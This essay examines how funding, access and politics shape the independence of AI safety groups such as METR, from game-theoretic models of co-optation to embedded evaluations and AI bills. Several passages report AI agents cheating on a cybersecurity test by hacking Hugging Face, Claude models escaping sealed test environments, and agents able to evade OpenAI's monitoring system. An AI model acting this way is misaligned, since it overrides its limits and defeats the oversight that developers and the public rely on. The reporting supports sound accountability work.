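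An example with invented numbers shows how the bargain changes as the ruler and the people want increasingly different policies. Suppose that people lose 4 from fines and injuries if they resist, and that the bishop's blessing makes obeying worth an extra 5 to them. They resist if they expect to be better off than if they obeyed.

| Gap between ruler and people | Expected gain from resisting | After the cost of 4 | After the bishop's blessing | What the bishop can charge |
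|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | −1 | −6 | Nothing, because people obey anyway |
| Medium | 6 | 2 | −3 | Something, because the blessing prevents a revolt |
| Large | 8 | 4 | −1 | More, because the ruler has more to lose |
| Very large | 12 | 8 | 3 | Nothing, because people resist anyway |

The bishop's bargaining power rises as the gap widens, because a successful revolt would force a policy on the ruler that the ruler likes even less. It then drops suddenly when the bishop's blessing is no longer enough to secure obedience. In the model, co-opting the bishop is therefore worthwhile only when discontent is neither very low nor very high.

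The bargain depends on two threats being credible. The ruler must be willing to use force against people who disobey, or they could ignore both the ruler and the bishop. The bishop must want roughly what the people want, or the ruler will not believe the bishop's threat to refuse. Broman points out that the bishop has a reason to exaggerate the people's anger. The model covers a single bargain, so it cannot show what happens once the ruler starts to discount the bishop's warnings.

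Broman built the model for rulers and local elites and applied it to the Ottoman Empire, whose sultans governed Orthodox Christians partly through their church. In the model, the population can organise resistance without the elite's help, whereas movement leaders often organise the protests themselves and so can withhold more than their approval. Their supporters can also leave or replace them more easily than a congregation can replace a bishop, and an elected government cannot always use force when talks fail.

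The argument probably still applies to movements in outline. AIDS researchers needed ACT UP's experts because many patients were breaking the rules of drug trials but would listen to activists. If patients had followed the rules, or had stopped trusting the activists, the researchers would have had less reason to give the activists seats on their committees.

### Why an institution may want independent critics

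Holdo and Bengtsson argue that an institution that wants outside approval should prefer what they call "mutually assured autonomy", in which it cooperates with its critics and each side respects the other's independence, because a co-opted critic's endorsement is worth little. Studies of movements usually assume instead that an institution would co-opt its critics if it could.

Holdo assumes that elites care only about keeping power, which makes his argument harder to dismiss as wishful. Even then, he finds that co-optation is often a poor choice for them. Elites face that choice when they prepare for contact, when they set the terms, and again in open confrontation, and they may not need legitimacy equally each time. A movement therefore cannot count on an arrangement it made when an institution badly needed approval, because that need may have passed by the time they disagree in public.

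The argument also assumes that people can recognise independence. Suppose a company sells ten products, five of them safe, and shoppers buy a product only if they think it is at least 60% likely to be safe. An independent consumer group tests the products and approves the five safe ones. A captured group approves all ten.

| | Sales with an independent group | Sales with a captured group |
|---|---|---|
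| Shoppers know which kind of group it is | 5 products | None |
| Shoppers think either kind equally likely | 5 products | 10 products |

If shoppers know that the group is captured, they learn nothing from its approval. They still think each product has a 50% chance of being safe, so they buy none. The company is better off with an independent group, as Holdo and Bengtsson's argument implies.

If shoppers cannot tell whether the group has been captured, they reason that a safe product always gets approval and an unsafe one gets it half the time, because the group is captured half the time. An approved product then has a two in three chance of being safe, which is enough for them to buy it. The company can therefore sell all ten products by capturing the group quietly, so it has good reason to protect the group's reputation for independence but no reason to keep the group independent.

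Something like this may happen in federal rulemaking. Officials reading a charity's comment may not know about company grants to the charity, like those Bertrand and colleagues traced, in which case they cannot take the grants into account.

Holdo's argument can fail in other ways. An institution may want a critic's silence more than its approval, and people rarely notice that a group has stopped saying something. The institution may need approval only until a vote or a sale goes through, and not mind if the truth comes out later. If there are many critics, it can leave them all independent and invite only the friendliest, whose approval will be sincere but not very informative.

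Quiet capture also harms groups that have stayed independent. If the shoppers in the example believed that three groups in four were captured, they would put the chance that an approved product was safe at about 57% and would stop buying. An honest group's approval would then be worth no more to the company than a captured one's. Honest groups therefore have a reason to publish their accounts and refuse some money they could safely take, so that outsiders can check their independence.

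## AI safety groups and the AI companies

AI safety groups find it especially hard to prove their independence, because people from their own movement founded some of the companies they want to restrain. The movement is made up of researchers, campaigners and donors who think that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Its closest ties are with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as the more cautious developer.

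### Founders from the movement

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all hoped to make AI development safer, but each new company also added a competitor. Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis was about machine superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google later bought it. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they did not trust Google to control such powerful technology. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they wanted a company that put safety first, and they believed they had to build the most advanced models to study the dangers properly.

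The movement's main foundation, Open Philanthropy, tried to gain influence over OpenAI directly. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed on its grant page that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president.

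People with ties to the movement still sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to remove him, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees credibly threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

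### Donors who hold Anthropic shares

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) calls Coefficient Giving (named Open Philanthropy until 2025) the main source of money for nonprofit work on AI. Gyges also points out that its primary funders, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are investors in Anthropic. Another large donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Tallinn is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many safety groups.

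Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling $81.3 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* At that valuation, a 1% stake was worth about $15 billion. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, so a founder who held 1% would give away about $12 billion, roughly 170 times what METR, one of the best-funded safety groups, raised in six months of 2026.

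The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, thinks this money already affects what people say. Its *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* describes Anthropic's leadership as "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field and says that groups hold back from criticising the company for fear of losing future grants or jobs. The claim about funding is exaggerated. Most of Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. CAIS itself received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $4 million in 2023, according to the foundation's grant pages.

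The claim about fear is more plausible, because the founders have yet to give away most of their money. The NAACP's leaders adjusted their proposal to suit the Garland Fund when it had a few hundred thousand dollars left. Anthropic's founders may have tens of billions to give and have not chosen most of the recipients, so even a group they have never funded can have a reason to be polite to them.

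### Jobs and friendships

AI companies also hire people from the movement. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, left in 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, but thought that careful people could do useful work inside such a company. He said he was speaking only for himself, although both employers' communications staff saw the post before he published it.

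Researchers can also leave, which is the only leverage they hold individually. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who wanted a pause in development, resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) found that the companies instead treated the resignation as a chance to advertise their own safety work, shortly before they hoped to sell shares to the public. One resignation does little harm to a company of several thousand people, and the atomic scientists found in the 1940s that a threat to stop work fails if enough colleagues stay.

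METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That standard seems reasonable for individual assessors, but it is hard to apply in a field so small that most qualified people have worked together.

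### METR's money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the team's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "informal" trials, for which the companies supplied computing credits and some non-public access.

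METR's funding rules have become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company, and it has never accepted money from the companies themselves. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that companies use to set charges for their models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product, and that METR would otherwise have to spend millions of dollars on them.

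METR's rule is stricter than the Environmental Defense Fund's because it also covers executives' personal gifts, but it still leaves out investors. METR lists among its supporters the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, and Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt also invested in Anthropic's first round. Gyges adds that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

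METR can probably risk displeasing any one of these donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that the organisation had received about $17 million that year through a group of philanthropists. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, or roughly $2 million for each of its 35 or so employees at the time. With so much money from so many donors, METR no longer fits Megan Ming Francis's description of the organisations that funders capture most easily. It depends on the AI companies mainly for access, which donors cannot replace.

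### Inside Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, comparing them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar on 12 September.

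Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover.

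METR seems to have bargained for some of this. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a good deal of control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal calling for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. Anthropic needed evaluators the public would believe, which is when Holdo expects an institution to respect its critics' independence.

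Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report, started in that tier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator is hard to reconcile with this standard. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other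 significant business. METR comes much closer to Anthropic's standard, although it needs Anthropic's permission, computers and offices to do the work.

### What METR has published about both companies

METR's early reviews of Anthropic were fairly friendly. METR (2025) examined a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as METR and Anthropic exchanged comments. In its next review, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions by set criteria, including how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

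METR was more critical of Anthropic once its staff were inside the company. On 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. As Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but still agreed that the risk was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected of future models.

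The complaint about the risk report is better evidence of independence than the estimate that Anthropic is speeding up. Investors might welcome that estimate, since Anthropic told prospective shareholders that faster development was strengthening its lead. The complaint implied that the company had not told the public enough about a danger, and METR published it less than three weeks before the share sale.

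METR criticised OpenAI more harshly. In October, a METR researcher and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported that they had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and had found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It signed a new agreement with METR less than a month after the report appeared.

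### Access that a company can withdraw

Readers cannot check METR's estimate themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR can tell the public that a redaction matters but can't show why, so public trust in its conclusions depends on its reputation.

Anthropic can also end the arrangement. Gyges thinks this invalidates the comparison with banking, because a bank supervisor works for the government and a bank cannot opt out of supervision. METR's staff know that Anthropic could remove them, and they might soften a report to avoid removal even if they had no friends at the company and no use for its tokens.

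Suppose METR values publishing a damaging finding at 3 and another year of access to an AI company at 10. If publishing carries a 20% risk of losing that access, the expected loss is 2, and METR should publish. If the risk is 40%, the expected loss is 4, and METR would do better to tone the finding down. The expected loss also grows as METR learns more from its access, because the access is then worth more.

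Expelling METR would hurt Anthropic too, and would probably have hurt it most in the five weeks between the announcement and the share sale. So far, METR has published criticism while Anthropic had strong reasons to tolerate it. Nobody has yet seen what happens if METR reports something that could delay a profitable model when Anthropic does not need investors' approval.

### OpenAI's four agreements

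On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. They differ a good deal in how much each assessor may see and say.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in outline |
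| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI must approve contact with employees |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

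OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as a first step. The programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

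The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce found an unreleased model behaving the same way, it could not tell the public, only the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as essential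 to the deal.

Critics thought these limits defeated the purpose. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

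Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made a similar argument and disclosed that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. It also questioned the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, and the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Too little time and too few people can therefore weaken an assessment even when the company hides nothing.

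Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He still considers all four assessors good choices and is glad that OpenAI voluntarily agreed to admit them. Political pressure probably helped, though. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to an accord it had signed at the White House, and that California sued the company the same week over what the state called a loss of control.

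### The FrontierMath benchmark

OpenAI had earlier paid for a test of its own models without the public knowing. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI systems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only then.

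Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors.

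Epoch's later conduct counts in its favour. When it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems, so the score did not show that the company had cheated. But a captured institute would have had little reason to publish such an awkward number. As with the Sierra Club's gas money, the secrecy did more damage than any change the funder is known to have made. Epoch AI's *Support us* now discloses the partnership with OpenAI, as well as contracts with large AI companies such as Google.

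### Subpoenas to critics

Some of OpenAI's other critics received no grants or access that it could withdraw. In 2025, co-founder Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company. OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised the plan, at least seven of them by NBC News's count.

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, the chief lawyer at Encode, a small group campaigning for an AI safety law in California. It asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group. Encode denied that Musk was. Joshua Achiam,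 a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

OpenAI asked Encode for a campaigner's messages about a state bill. It had a fair reason to ask whether a rival was funding the opposition in court, but that doesn't explain why it needed those messages. Encode refused to hand them over and kept campaigning, and the bill became law that September. The Midas Project, a watchdog with very few staff, was hit harder. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers would no longer cover it. A company with a large legal budget can therefore make criticism harder even for groups that take no funding from it.

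### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to withhold the movement's approval from Anthropic when that approval seemed most valuable. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS helped launch *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules. CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories a rare coalition.

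At least 80 people had signed the petition when The National reported on it in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the total later passed 1,000. The signatories included Nobel laureates, campaigners for a slowdown such as Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, and people who want AI to develop faster. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed a month after Anthropic said it was discussing an evaluation partnership with his company.

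In February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. The commitment was part of a policy under which a developer adds protections as its models become more capable. METR had helped pioneer the idea behind such policies, and many companies had adopted it. This was probably the evaluators' most important success, but Anthropic could weaken its own policy without anyone's permission.

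Calvin made similar criticisms, complaining about Anthropic's enormous spending on computing and a bill it had drafted for Congress. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responded by pointing to the company's support for California's safety law and for limits on chip exports, its delayed release of a powerful model, its dispute with the Defense Department, and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The gift would be worth about $75 billion at the offering price. These decisions required sacrifices, so they are hard to dismiss as branding, but they do not answer the charge that Anthropic is speeding up the development it calls dangerous.

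The statement did not stop the largest share offering on record. One day was too short to change many investors' minds, and most presumably cared more about profits than about safety researchers' opinions. The statement may have more effect on graduates deciding where to work, because they have other offers and often care about a company's reputation.

CAIS also has its own interests. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a token salary, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin was among the signatories. CAIS is asking readers to be suspicious of much the same kind of tie, though its own ties don't make the accusations false.

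### Influence, silence or service

People who work inside the companies, or closely with them, can point to specific results. After outsiders with deep access told OpenAI that it was not monitoring some training runs, it started monitoring them. An organisation that refused all contact could not have found the problem, nor could one with only a seat on an advisory board. This is why METR's position looks different from co-optation in the narrow sense.

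It is hard to prove that access and money keep safety groups from criticizing AI companies, because a group's silence can have several causes. Many safety groups did not sign the statement against Anthropic. Some may have feared for their funding, while others may think Anthropic is the best of the developers or that its critics should concentrate on legislation. Comparing groups that do and do not rely on Anthropic's shareholders would help, especially if it tracked the same groups before and after a grant, as Bertrand and colleagues did with companies and charities. The silence is not complete, since the signers include people like Soares, whose institute has received money from Tallinn.

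A third set of critics thinks the safety groups serve Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of stirring up fear to win regulations that would help it. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, reported that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. The groups and the company do share donors, but many people in the groups were warning about AI long before Anthropic existed. If they were working for the company, they would hardly have accused it of understating risks or called its safety reputation a sham.

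The groups find a weaker version of this criticism harder to answer. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Companies may be more comfortable discussing extinction than those harms. If so, donors who sincerely fear extinction could help the companies just by funding groups that share their fear, which would be a form of channeling.

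Before most of these arrangements existed, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* examined how companies might influence American AI policy. For the paper, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and the status that officials give to people from the industry in seven.

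Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and they worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules designed to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public, so the close ties the experts described were not enough. The paper recommended independent funding for the field. METR has since found some, but it still needs a company's permission to enter its offices, unless a law requires the company to let it in.

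## AI safety groups, governments and parties

A law could require AI companies to admit outside evaluators. AI safety groups have tried to get such laws by working inside governments, by bargaining with companies over the wording of bills and, since 2025, by funding election campaigns. They have helped pass laws in California and New York, but none in Congress.

### Two institutes and a change of president

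Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. AI companies voluntarily let the institutes test new models for dangerous abilities. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit in which METR began, as its head of AI safety. Days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the order and the British institute among the main results of the movement's "inside game", its strategy of working through jobs in government, companies and think tanks.

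Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Both institutes survived under new names. In February Britain's became the AI Security Institute, which would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias and free speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to work with companies voluntarily, test for threats to national security and study rival countries' models. No statute lets either institute hold back a dangerous model. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

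The testing probably continued because security officials wanted it for their own reasons. The duty to report depended on an order that a new president could cancel without anyone else's approval. Officials in Washington also stopped listening to advocates. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) observed that senior officials were watching where AI safety money went and readily dismissed advice from the groups that received it. These groups had nothing to withhold from Trump, who had won without their votes or donations. Nixon's science advisers were in much the same position when he abolished their committee.

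The administration also turned against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress had been less willing to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

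Trump's officials did sometimes intervene against the companies. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, but they did not use any procedure that safety groups had helped to write.

### SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed the California bill SB 1047. It would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to develop or used a set amount of computing power, and developers would have needed a way to turn a model off, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024). Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, the small campaign group that OpenAI later subpoenaed.

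Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. He amended it in August, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened it. He dropped a new state oversight body and limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before its model had done harm. CoinGeek quotes Wiener as saying that the amendments did not reflect "100 percent of the changes requested by Anthropic". On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) fairly describes this wording as cautious. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September.

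Anthropic could walk away from these talks and lose nothing, since without a bill it would have had no new rules to follow. Wiener could also have gone ahead without Anthropic, but other large developers opposed the bill, and a favorable statement from one large developer might have answered the charge that the bill would drive the industry out of the state. Seeking that statement was a reasonable bet, but the decision belonged to Newsom, and neither Wiener nor the safety groups had much they could withhold from him.

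Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic was the first big AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic's endorsement (2025) cited the lessons of SB 1047, and Newsom signed the new bill that September. Advocates got a narrower law than SB 1047, which would have required companies to take care to prevent a catastrophe and build in an off switch. SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing. It is hard to know whether advocates could have won a stronger law, because the veto had shown only what Newsom would refuse.

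### Rival ballot measures for children

Californians can also bypass the legislature and the governor by gathering enough petition signatures to put a proposed law to a popular vote. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, took this route in October 2025 after Newsom vetoed a bill it supported that would have restricted children's use of chatbots. OpenAI filed a competing measure in December. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals, and OpenAI promised at least $10 million for the campaign.

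Common Sense and OpenAI could each leave the negotiations and harm the other's campaign. Common Sense could put a strict measure to voters who were already worried about chatbots and children. OpenAI could fund a rival campaign to confuse those voters, and if two conflicting measures pass in California, the one with more votes prevails. Merging their measures spared each side an expensive fight that it might lose.

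Common Sense was therefore in a better position than Wiener had been, since it did not need a governor's signature. But under the agreement, its main source of campaign money was the company whose product it wanted to regulate, which made the agreement harder to leave. The partners reportedly shelved the ballot measure soon afterwards and sought a bill instead, so Common Sense again needed legislators' votes and the governor's approval.

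### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The bill would also override some state laws. CNA points out that Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate."

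Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's version had weaker enforcement and did more to override the states. He worried most that the Republican Congress, which would still sit for some weeks after the November election, might pass such a bill while it could.

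Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but suggested there was a good reason for this, since a president who disliked a company could easily abuse a power to shut down models in an emergency. Anthropic had grounds to fear this, because the Pentagon had banned it in February and the government made it suspend its models four months later.

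Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics two days after the leak. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), he conceded that the wording on state laws was too imprecise and said the company would rewrite it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also promised to review the thresholds for harm and ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer hires whichever evaluator seems most lenient.

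Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the break-in at Hugging Face that July, the best example yet of AI agents escaping control, would have fallen below the draft's thresholds. He also thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, made the opposite complaint, that the bill would cover too many start-ups.

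Two years after Wiener changed a bill to win Anthropic's approval, Anthropic was changing one to win back its critics. They were in a strong position to refuse because they had the FRONTIER Act as an alternative and good reason to expect a friendlier Congress in January. Above all, the laws in California and New York would stay in force if Congress passed nothing, so companies that wanted a single national rule needed a federal bill more than the safety groups did.

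The refusal seems to have worked so far. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that her new version would also require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering proceeding without him.

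### Who pays for the campaigns

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which wants stricter rules, has a nonpartisan super PAC of the same name, a Democratic one called Jobs and Democracy and a Republican one called Defending Our Values. The three have ties to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

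Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and many newspapers assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that the company had forbidden this, which Anthropic disclosed only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, on the condition that the nonprofit not use it to support or oppose any federal, state or local candidate, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

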